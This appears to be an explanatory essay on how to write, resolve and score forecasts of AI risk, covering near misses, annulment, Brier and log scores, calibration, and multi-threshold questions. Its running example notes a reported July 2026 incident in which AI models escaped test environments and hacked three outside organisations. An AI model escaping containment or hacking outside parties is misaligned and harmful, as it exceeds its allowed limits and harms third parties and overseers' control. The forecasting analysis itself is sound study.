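# How to resolve and score AI risk forecasts so that near misses count as evidence

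## Questions, outcomes and scores

Forecasting, as platforms and tournaments practise it, means assigning probabilities to possible future events and later checking those probabilities against what happened. People have forecast elections, epidemics and wars this way, and now also forecast the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as the chance that AI systems will cripple infrastructure, cause mass deaths or wipe out humanity.

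A forecasting question is a question about a future event or quantity, with a deadline, that people answer with probabilities. On Metaculus, an online platform that scores thousands of forecasters, a typical question has the form "Will [event] happen by [date]?", and a forecaster might answer 20%.

### The parts of a question

A question about AI risk might read: "Will AI agents acting without authorisation cause at least $1 billion of damage before the end of 2027?" AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers and networks by themselves. The scenario has precedents. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped test environments and hacked three outside organisations, little more than a week after its rival OpenAI disclosed a similar incident (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026).

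The example contains an event (agents cause damage without authorisation), a threshold ($1 billion) and a deadline (31 December 2027). The detailed rules usually also specify a source, the publication or dataset that will supply the figure, and a judge, the person or body who reads the source and gives the answer. The written rules covering all five parts are called the resolution criteria. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract: if two diligent readers interpret them differently, one will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own.

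For that reason, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms pedantically, say how edge cases should count, and name a fallback in case the chosen source stops publishing. Only Metaculus administrators may resolve questions. They normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though they make exceptions for important ones. A question about whether an AI system contributed to a billion-dollar loss would need such an exception.

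The guidelines also include a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. One of the failing examples is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because there is no agreed way to define an AI's goals or tell one type from another.

The $1 billion question does better, but a clairvoyant would still want to know what "damage" covers. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a comparison of similar questions on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, shows how far the definitions differ:

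- One Manifold question counts only direct damage, leaves out falls in share prices, and values each death at $10 million.
- Two Metaculus questions require a malfunction, and exclude disasters that people ordered or negligently allowed.
- Another Manifold question also counts harm from people who misuse AI.

A reader of that comparison pointed out that the sudden popularity of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek had moved the technology sector by about $1 trillion, and asked whether that should count.

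"Without authorisation" is no easier to interpret. In the July incidents, Anthropic's testers set the models a hacking exercise and told them, wrongly, that they had no internet access. The models were pursuing their assigned task, but the organisations they broke into had not consented. Whether such agents act without authorisation depends on whose permission the question refers to.

### Resolution and scoring

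Two separate steps follow once the deadline has passed. Resolution is the act of recording the answer. Scoring compares each forecast with that record.

A real question similar to the example shows that resolution comes before scoring. In May 2023 dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country...*, asked Metaculus users whether people would widely attribute a disaster of that size to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasting closed on 31 December 2024, and the platform resolved the question as No on 15 January 2025. This resolution did not depend on the predictions of the 84 forecasters, who as a group had put the chance at 1%. A formula called a scoring rule then used the outcome to give each forecast a numerical score. Tournaments favour proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

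People who complain that a forecast got an unfair score often confuse recording the outcome with scoring the forecast. An organiser can change the scoring formula without changing what the judge records, or have the judge record more than Yes or No and keep the same formula. A score can draw only on what the judge recorded, so if that was just No, no formula can recover the fact that the damage came to $0.9 billion. A judge may also cancel the question (annulment), in which case nobody gets a score. This has happened to roughly 8% of Metaculus questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

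### Calibration, and what one outcome can tell

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 70% probability to each of ten unrelated events is well calibrated at that level if about seven of them happen, and was probably overconfident if only four do.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, so a person who answered 30% to every one of them would be close to perfectly calibrated. That person would still be useless as a forecaster because they would lack discrimination, the ability to tell more likely cases from less likely ones.

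A single outcome reveals little about calibration, because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. The ideal answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but the event either happens or doesn't. Bosse and colleagues give the example of telling a sound 70% forecast from a poor 60% one, which takes many questions. If the true chance of each event is 60%, seven or more out of ten will still happen 38% of the time, so ten questions are too few to tell the two forecasts apart. With a hundred questions, the expected counts are 60 and 70, and chance alone commonly moves either count by about five.

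The problem is worse when the probabilities are small. Suppose one forecaster gives the $1 billion question a 1% chance of resolving Yes, another gives it 10%, and it resolves No. The first gave No a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the outcome favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. A Yes would have favoured the second by a factor of 10, but both considered a Yes unlikely.

### Three troublesome endings

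The tidy cases are those in which agents plainly cause many billions of dollars of damage or plainly cause none. Others are harder.

A near miss is an outcome that falls short of a question's threshold by a small margin in size, time or a single condition. If the threshold is $1 billion in losses by the end of 2027, and an agent that everyone agrees was unauthorised causes $0.9 billion in losses at a shipping company by then, the outcome is a near miss in size. If the losses reach $1 billion on 3 January 2028, it is a near miss in time. The question resolves No in both cases, but a No would also be recorded if AI agents had done no harm. The record therefore omits how close the outcome came, which is the most interesting thing to learn from the question. Yes answers also lose information, since losses of $1.1 billion and $500 billion are recorded the same way.

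Now suppose the damage is $3 billion and the cause is uncertain. Investigators find an AI agent in the wrecked network, along with traces of a criminal gang that may have been steering it. The loss is well over the threshold, but this is an ambiguous event, meaning that informed people disagree about whether the criteria were met. Such a question may tend to resolve No because, as Metaculus acknowledges, placing a heavy burden of proof on those who say that something happened favors that answer.

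A forecasting question can be hard to resolve even when the facts are known, because its wording is unclear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it. The term "AI" can be ambiguous too. *What could small scale disasters from AI look like* discusses a draft question about events that kill 100 people or cost $1 billion. One reader suggested MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software that many blame for more than 100 deaths, but it is very unclear how much of MCAS counts as AI.

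In the last ending there is no damage. A group of agents was about to attack a widely used payment system, but the day before, the vendor happened to issue a patch that closed the hole they relied on. Security experts say that without the patch the losses would have passed $1 billion. This is a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The recorded answer is No, with no shortfall to measure and no doubt about whether the criteria were met. Investigators might one day establish who was steering the agent in the $3 billion case, but nobody can rerun 2027 without the patch. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that nobody can ever objectively resolve conjectures about untried policies, and the same is true of the claim about the patch. The paper also mentions that forecasters often defend a failed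 prediction by saying it would have been on target if someone had not bungled a policy. Such a claim may well be true, but the person who makes it often has a reputation to protect.

Real cases can combine these problems. If loss estimates range from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, the event is ambiguous and may be a near miss. If the patch arrived halfway through the attack and stopped the losses at $0.9 billion, the event is a near miss, and saying that losses would have been higher without the patch is a counterfactual claim.

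### Why AI risk questions suffer more than most

These problems can affect any forecasting question, but AI risk questions are more exposed to them, partly because they concern rare events. The 2023 infrastructure question resolved No, as did Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs...* (2023), on which 132 forecasters had put the chance at close to zero. A string of such results is weak evidence of skill. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred independent events, they should expect one Yes, but there is a 37% chance that they will see none. AI risk questions are also not independent, since one advance in what agents can do would shift the odds on dozens of them together.

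The largest tournament on existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival, ran into this difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with proven forecasting records) in 2022 and could check 38 near-term questions by mid-2025. Simple algorithms did well on these. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* attributes this partly to the many questions about low-probability events that did not occur. Accuracy on the near-term questions also did not correlate with participants' beliefs about existential risk, so the results could not show whose long-run fears deserved more weight.

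Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, and it did. This alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Alexander also observes that leading forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, which is stronger evidence of error.

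Long deadlines make the problem worse, because many of the questions that matter most run for decades and forecasters cannot correct their habits until they get feedback. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They point out that no one has a track record at predicting it, because it has not arrived. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, fuzzy ones. Their example of a short question is whether an AI system will score above 90% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by 2025, and their example of a long one is when systems will achieve human-level general intelligence. The first is easy to check, but people want to know the answer to the second.

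Karger and colleagues call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question is rigorous if a judge can settle it cleanly and soon, and relevant if it bears on the decision or danger that people care about. The most relevant questions may take decades to settle, which may be too late for the answer to be useful, while questions that settle quickly are often of debatable importance. They advise using a mix of both kinds and improving each where it is weak.

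For rigor, they propose clusters of early-warning indicators that are easy to check, linked to the long-run outcome, and as little correlated with one another as possible. A more demanding version is a tree of conditional questions. In their illustration, forecasters first consider whether AI will score above 70% on a test of programming skill by 2030. If it does, the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45%; if it does not, the chance is 10%. At the ends of the branches, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%. A contrasting tree begins with whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, and the chance of such growth is 15% either way. The numbers are invented, but the contrast shows that a short-run question is worth asking when its answer should change the longer-run forecasts.

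The paper proposes reciprocal scoring for questions that no one can settle in time, or ever. This method scores forecasters on how well they predict the median forecast of another skilled group, so they get feedback within days. The paper acknowledges that two groups can agree and both be wrong. The indicators also have a weakness, because someone has to choose them by judging what will turn out to matter.

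Better forecasters will not remove the trade-off. Alexander reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, which makes good forecasts easy to produce in large numbers, but a good forecast on a poorly chosen question still doesn't tell people what they need to know. The $1 billion question is a compromise. People who worry about rogue agents want to know whether such agents are becoming harder to contain and how much worse the next incident could be. Few of them care about that exact sum, but a round figure lets a judge give an answer in early 2028. Wording such as "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" is a similar compromise, because a judge can check what people say about a cause more easily than the cause itself.

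## Hit-or-miss grading, the Brier score and the log score

Once a judge has recorded Yes or No, the organiser needs a formula to grade each forecast. Three are common. In the formulas below, p is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes, and o is the recorded outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No.

Hit-or-miss grading marks a forecast right if it fell on the correct side of 50%, whatever the exact number. A forecaster's accuracy is the share of their forecasts marked right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies of AI forecasters that report accuracy among their measures.

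The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

It runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Some authors, including Karger and colleagues, double it, which changes no ranking.

The log score uses the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(p) if Yes, −ln(1 − p) if No

Both the Brier score and the log score are penalties here, so lower is better. The best log score is 0, and there is no upper limit. Many authors drop the minus sign from the log score, which makes higher scores better.

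The table applies the three formulas to forecasts of a catastrophe.

| Forecast | Hit-or-miss if No | Brier if No | Log if No | Brier if Yes | Log if Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | right | 0.000004 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 6.21 |
| 2% | right | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 0.960 | 3.91 |
| 40% | right | 0.16 | 0.511 | 0.360 | 0.92 |
| 60% | wrong | 0.36 | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.51 |

If a catastrophe does not happen, hit-or-miss grading gives forecasts of 2% and 40% the same mark, although the second forecaster thought it nearly as likely as not. Forecasts of 49% and 51% get opposite marks, although they hardly differ. On questions about rare disasters, anyone who always forecasts below 50% will have an almost perfect record. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting right and wrong answers "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters.

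### Why honesty gives the best expected score

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is q and reports p. The Brier penalty will be (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected penalty is therefore

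q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is better than any other.

For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)], which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at p = q, so forecasters again do best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

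Under hit-or-miss grading, a forecaster who believes an event has a 2% chance expects to be right 98% of the time with any report below 50%. Reporting 2% gives the best expected score, but so does reporting 0% or 49%. Hit-or-miss grading is therefore not strictly proper, and Paleka and colleagues advise against using accuracy as the main measure on yes-or-no questions.

These proofs concern the expected score, so they may not apply when forecasters compete for a prize. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction contests at the University of York and explains that a reward must be proportional to the score to keep forecasters honest. A prize for first place encourages those who are behind to gamble and the leader to play safe. MacKay was leading the 2010 contest with a few games to go, and submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones.

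AI risk tournaments are especially open to such gambling because many of their questions share a cause. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a long series of coin flips. A hidden toss decides beforehand whether every flip will have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. An honest forecaster, not knowing which, says 50% each time and gets a log penalty of 0.69 per flip. One rival always says two-thirds and another always says one-third. The rival who guessed the hidden toss correctly can expect a penalty of 0.64 per flip, and the other 0.87. In a long contest, the honest forecaster therefore beats one rival but almost always loses to the other. In a tournament on AI risk, the speed of AI progress could be the hidden toss.

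### Calibration, discrimination and base uncertainty

An average Brier score mixes several things that an organiser may want to know separately. A 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy splits it into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let f be the share of all questions that resolved Yes. For each group k, let wₖ be its share of the questions, pₖ the stated probability and fₖ the share that resolved Yes. Then

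average Brier score = f(1 − f) + Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)²

The term f(1 − f) is the base uncertainty, which is the score a forecaster would get by giving every question the probability f. The next term measures miscalibration. The last term measures discrimination, and the formula subtracts it because more discrimination improves the score.

In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hundred cardinals enter a conclave, and forecasters estimate each one's chance of becoming pope. One forecaster gives everyone 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

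| Forecaster | Base uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Picks front-runners | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 |

The forecaster who gave everyone 1% has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The other forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the front-runners won rather than the forecast one in ten, but better discrimination outweighs this.

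The split works best when all the questions are of one kind, such as whether it will rain each day. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that in a mixed tournament the overall share of Yes answers means little because it depends on which outcomes someone happened to label Yes. "Will damage reach $1 billion?" and "Will damage stay below $1 billion?" have opposite answers. Swapping one for the other does not affect the Brier score, but it changes f and therefore the measured calibration and discrimination. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the parts over the possible labellings.

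If every question about AI catastrophes resolves No, then f and every fₖ are zero, so base uncertainty and discrimination are also zero and the average Brier score is just the average of p². Whoever gave the lowest probabilities gets the best score, and we can't tell from the record whether a forecaster knew which years or systems were more dangerous.

### A 2% risk reported as 0.2%

Suppose many independent questions each have a true 2% chance of resolving Yes. A careful forecaster reports 2% every time and a complacent one reports 0.2%. The complacent forecaster's error is serious because it understates the danger by a factor of ten.

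From the proof above, the complacent forecaster's expected Brier penalty is higher by (0.002 − 0.02)² = 0.000324 per question. The expected gap in log score is

0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.002) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.998) = 0.0461 − 0.0178 ≈ 0.028

The two scores are on different scales, so the log gap's larger size is not meaningful by itself. Each gap has to be compared with the variation due to luck. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the method for rare yes-or-no events. On any one question, the gap between two forecasters can take only two values, one for No and one for Yes. Its standard deviation is the distance between those values multiplied by √(q(1 − q)). Here that multiplier is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14.

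| Complacent penalty minus careful penalty | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| If No (98% of the time) | −0.000396 | −0.0182 |
| If Yes (2% of the time) | 0.035604 | 2.3026 |
| Expected gap | 0.000324 | 0.0282 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00504 | 0.325 |

Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n, and the result is the standard error. The expected gap equals two standard errors when

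- Brier: n = (2 × 0.00504 / 0.000324)² ≈ 970
- Log: n = (2 × 0.325 / 0.0282)² ≈ 530

A tournament with 50 independent questions of this kind each year would need about 19 years with the Brier score, or 11 with the log score, to reduce the complacent forecaster's chance of being ahead to roughly 2%.

Shorter contests are much less reliable. Each forecaster gives the same probability every time, so the result depends only on the number of Yes answers. Over 100 questions, the complacent forecaster wins on Brier score if there is at most one Yes answer, which happens 40% of the time, and on log score only if there are none, which happens 13% of the time.

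The Brier score has another weakness with rare events. Serafini and colleagues note that, because it depends on the absolute size of an error, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true chance. If the true chance is 2%, forecasting 0% adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty, while forecasting 5% adds 0.0009. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) gives a similar example of a daily event whose true chance is 10%. Over 100 days, a constant forecast of 0% adds 1 point to the expected total, while a constant 25% adds 2.25. Yet someone deciding whether to prepare for the event would be better off with the 25% forecast.

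Rare events also count for little when an organiser averages their scores with those of common ones. Paleka and colleagues consider a set of 100 questions, half of them coin tosses and half with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but lowers the average score on the tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.1 overall, and so ranks higher. A tournament that mixes questions about AI catastrophes and elections will therefore mostly reward skill at forecasting elections.

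### How many questions it takes to separate forecasters

Published estimates mostly concern easier cases, where probabilities range widely and both answers are common. They still call for a lot of questions.

MacKay compares someone who knows the true probabilities with a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points on events with even odds. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of a better Brier score after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay suggests that if two real forecasters' probabilities typically differ by ten points, a gap of more than 0.02 between their Brier scores over 100 questions is good evidence that one is more skilled. MacKay won the 2010 York contest, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck.

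Metaculus Journal's *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated a thousand contests between a perfect forecaster and rivals whose forecasts contained random errors. With 50 questions, the rival with the largest errors beat the perfect forecaster's log score 8% of the time. A rival with half as much noise, whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so 24% of the time. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference in less than half of the runs. The simulated questions were independent, so a real tournament with related questions would need more questions.

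Picking the best forecaster from a large field is harder than comparing two. Aldous simulated 100-question tournaments and found that a forecaster with a typical error of 10 percentage points beat one with a typical error of 15 points about three times in four. In a simulated field of 300 contestants with typical errors from zero to 30 points, the winner was most often someone ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won. The best all gave nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same scores, while the less accurate contestants varied more, and a few of them happened to err in the direction that events took. The effect weakened when Aldous removed the near-perfect contestants, but the winners still came from among the best less often than one might expect.

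The best human forecasters also earned their record in the easier range. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the US intelligence tournaments in which superforecasters proved themselves used more than 400 questions over four years, about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. They accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping. A superforecaster's 0.2% for an AI catastrophe may deserve more trust than a stranger's, but those tournaments did not test whether it does.

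### The penalty for saying "impossible"

Karger and colleagues recommend the log score for existential risk because it is more sensitive to differences among small probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it 1 in 1,000 and another gave it 1 in a million. Their Brier penalties are nearly identical, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their log penalties are 6.9 and 13.8. A third forecaster, who gave it zero, gets a Brier penalty of 1 and can recover on later questions, but the log penalty is infinite and no later success can offset it. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. Karger and colleagues think the infinite penalty suits a field in which wrongly ruling out a disaster is such a grave mistake.

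People do make forecasts of 0% and 100%. When the York contests switched to log scores after 2014, some players put 100% on the wrong outcome towards the end and finished with infinitely bad scores. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of how good forecasters write, used Brier scores and noted that forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% were "not uncommon" in its data and would need adjusting before anyone could apply a log score.

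The main objection to the log score is that a single outcome can decide a ranking, even if nobody forecasts 0%. If one forecaster always gives 0.01% and another always gives 2%, each No puts the first slightly further ahead, but one Yes cancels the gains from about 264 No outcomes under the log score and about 99 under the Brier score.

That weight is defensible if the Yes is correct, since the rival's forecast gave the event 200 times the probability. But if the Yes is a recording error, one mistake outweighs hundreds of correctly recorded results. An expert who checked 100 answers that AI agents had recorded for Bosse and colleagues found two with Yes and No reversed.

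Errors also change what forecasters should report. Paleka and colleagues prove this for a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with a fixed share of answers flipped at random. If 5% are flipped, forecasters get their best log score by never going below about 9% or above 91%. AI catastrophe questions are not spread evenly, so these limits do not apply to them, but forecasters would still have reason to raise their lowest probabilities.

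Organisers can limit the damage by capping how extreme a forecast may be, but some caps reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to forecast, shows that the log score is no longer proper if the probability of the actual outcome never counts as less than 0.1%. If the event happens, every report from 0% to 0.1% gets the same penalty of 6.9. If it does not happen, lower reports still score better. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% can therefore expect a better score by reporting zero than by reporting their true belief.

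It is safer to adjust the report before scoring, whichever way the question resolves, so that 0% always counts as the minimum allowed probability. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a minimum of one in a million and a matching maximum, which limits the penalty to 13.8. Forecasters whose beliefs lie within these limits still do best by reporting honestly. Those who believe the chance is below the minimum gain nothing by going below it, but they also have no reason to distinguish between probabilities that small.

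Choosing a cap therefore means judging which distinctions matter. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) makes this precise for the Brier score, assuming that each user of a forecast acts when the probability exceeds some cutoff. Limiting forecasts to a range before scoring them then amounts to averaging the loss from wrong decisions over users whose cutoffs lie in that range. A minimum of 1% leaves out everyone who would act on a 0.1% risk, as many people would if the risk were human extinction. A minimum of one in a million includes them, but it also gives far more weight to a question wrongly resolved Yes, so lower minimums require more careful checking of the answers.

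### Whether underestimates should cost more

Karger and colleagues report that some scholars consider underestimating an existential risk much worse than overestimating it, and want scores to reflect this. Others reply that abandoning proper scoring rules would ruin forecasters' credibility.

The simplest version of the proposal multiplies the penalty by some factor, say ten, whenever the answer is Yes. The expected Brier penalty becomes 10q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at

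p = 10q / (10q + 1 − q)

A forecaster who believes the chance is 2% now gets the best expected score by reporting 17%, and the same holds for the log score. A reader could convert the 17% back into 2% if everyone followed the formula, but if only some forecasters did, the reader could not tell whether a 17% was sincere or inflated.

An international project in earthquake forecasting, another field concerned with rare disasters, ranked models with a "parimutuel gambling score", in which each model in effect bets against the others. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is generally improper, so a false model can score better on average than the true one. The direction of the bias depends on which other models take part.

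Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters should keep their values out of their forecasts and give policymakers unbiased probabilities. Policymakers should then decide how much more they fear a missed catastrophe than a false alarm. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, the paper argues, researchers should educate them rather than raise the numbers. It also makes the testable prediction that people who think catastrophe is imminent will be the most willing to overestimate the risks, and will insist that the inflated figures are their true beliefs.

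Tetlock and colleagues defend the same division of labour against the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and co-authors, who would rather raise the alarm about systemic dangers even if many alarms are false. Tetlock's group illustrates the choice with approximate figures for questions of middling probability. With forecasts as good as the superforecasters', an alarm that catches 84% of real threats also goes off for 50% of harmless cases, and one that catches 99% goes off for 90%. With ordinary forecasters, the false alarm rates for catching the same shares of threats rise to 67% and 96%. Better forecasting reduces the number of false alarms at any given level of safety, but it is up to policymakers to decide how many to tolerate.

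A rule can, however, treat Yes and No differently and still be proper. In MacKay's rule for earthquakes, the forecaster always receives 1 − p, and the organiser adds ln(p), which is negative, if an earthquake happens. If the probability of an earthquake is q, the expected reward is 1 − p + q ln(p), which is highest at p = q. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the fixed reward by about a tenth, but reduces the deduction for an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* tests a proper rule with limited penalties that penalises wrongly calling an event impossible twice as heavily as wrongly calling it certain.

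These rules meet part of the demand by penalizing certain underestimates more heavily without giving anyone a reason to report a number they don't believe. People who want the published forecasts themselves to err on the high side will still object. Karger and colleagues reply convincingly that policymakers can add a safety margin to an honest 2% but cannot reliably remove one that forecasters have hidden. However, the separation of facts from values is less complete than they suggest, because choosing the log score over the Brier score already involves a judgment about which errors matter most. Tetlock and colleagues describe log scoring as a way to tailor a score to what decision-makers care about.

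### The same score for $0.9 billion and for nothing

Consider two forecasters on the $1 billion question about AI agents. One expects damage of around $0.9 billion, thinks it could easily be somewhat more, and gives Yes a 40% chance. The other expects no damage at all and gives Yes a 2% chance. The damage comes to $0.9 billion, so the judge records No.

Hit-or-miss grading marks both forecasts right. The Brier penalties are 0.16 for the first forecaster and 0.0004 for the second, and the log penalties are 0.511 and 0.020. The first forecaster foresaw almost exactly what happened but does far worse on both scores than the second, who foresaw none of it.

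If the agents had caused no damage, every one of those numbers would be the same. When o is 0, the Brier penalty is p² and the log penalty is −ln(1 − p), and neither contains a term for the amount of damage. Both rules are proper, so the first forecaster was still right to say 40%, but they reward only a good estimate of the chance that damage reaches $1 billion. Capping the forecasts or weighting the errors differently changes the penalties equally whether the damage was $0.9 billion or zero. Scoring forecasts of the whole distribution of damage can separate those two outcomes, but only if the judge records an amount.

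## Replacing one threshold with a quantity or a series of thresholds

A judge who records "$0.9 billion" instead of "No" preserves the evidence of a near miss. How much this helps depends on how far the threshold is from typical outcomes.

### What a yes-or-no record discards

Suppose the logarithm of the damage AI agents cause each year follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Researchers know its standard deviation σ and want to estimate its mean μ. The logarithm of the threshold lies c standard deviations above the mean. Let φ(c) be the height of the standard normal curve at c, and Φ(c) the share of the area under the curve to the left of c. The chance that the question resolves Yes is then 1 − Φ(c).

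If the judge records the amount every year for n years, the average of the logarithms estimates μ with a variance of σ²/n. If the judge records only Yes or No, researchers have to infer μ from the share of years that resolved Yes. That share has a variance of Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))/n. A small rise in μ raises the chance of a Yes by φ(c)/σ times as much, so an error in the share becomes an error in μ that is σ/φ(c) times as large. When n is large, the estimate of μ therefore has a variance of

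σ²Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c)) / [nφ(c)²]

Dividing σ²/n by this variance gives the fraction of the information about μ that a yes-or-no record keeps:

φ(c)² / [Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))]

| Threshold's distance from the centre | Chance of Yes | Information kept | Yes-or-no years worth one recorded amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 13% | 7.6 |
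| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 1.5% | 69 |

If a typical year brings $10 million of damage and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the $1 billion threshold is two standard deviations above that. A yes-or-no record of whether damage crossed it then keeps only 13% of the information that the exact amount would provide. Adding thresholds at $10 million and $100 million raises the share to 78%.

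The calculation assumes independent years, a constant centre and accurate loss figures. AI damage probably satisfies none of these, since the technology changes quickly and loss estimates are rough. Years with no damage do not fit the curve either, because zero has no logarithm. The calculation also overstates how informative a single threshold is, because it assumes the spread is known. If σ is unknown, the share of Yes answers shows only how many standard deviations separate the threshold from the centre, and many combinations of centre and spread give the same share. At least two thresholds are needed to distinguish between them.

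The formula also measures information about the centre of the distribution, while people who worry about AI care more about the extremes. Small losses are evidence about large ones only if the same curve describes both.

### Ana and Ben on three thresholds

Ana and Ben forecast the damage that unauthorised AI agents will cause before the end of 2027. The organiser asks separately whether the damage will reach $0.1 billion, $1 billion and $10 billion. It comes to $0.9 billion. The table shows their Brier penalties.

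| Threshold | Answer | Ana's forecast | Ana's penalty | Ben's forecast | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.81 |
| $1 billion | No | 20% | 0.04 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| $10 billion | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.5% | 0.000025 |
| Sum | | | 0.29 | | 0.81 |

Ben wins easily on the $1 billion question alone, but Ana wins over the series because Ben thought even $0.1 billion in damage was unlikely. If there had been no damage, Ben would have won the series with a total of 0.01, while Ana's would still have been 0.29, so the series does not reward alarm regardless of the outcome.

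Comparing the probabilities directly gives the same result. Ana gave a 30% chance to damage between $0.1 billion and $1 billion (50% minus 20%) and Ben gave it 8%, so the outcome favours Ana by a factor of almost four. A No on the $1 billion question alone would have favoured Ben by a factor of about 1.2.

The sum in the last row is the ranked probability score. If Pₖ is the forecast chance of reaching threshold k, and oₖ is 1 if the quantity reaches it and 0 if not, then

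Ranked probability score = Σ (Pₖ − oₖ)²

With more and more thresholds, the sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, define it as

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be no more than z, y is its actual value, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is no more than z and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for a single threshold at z. If a forecaster assigns 100% probability to one value, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the actual value.

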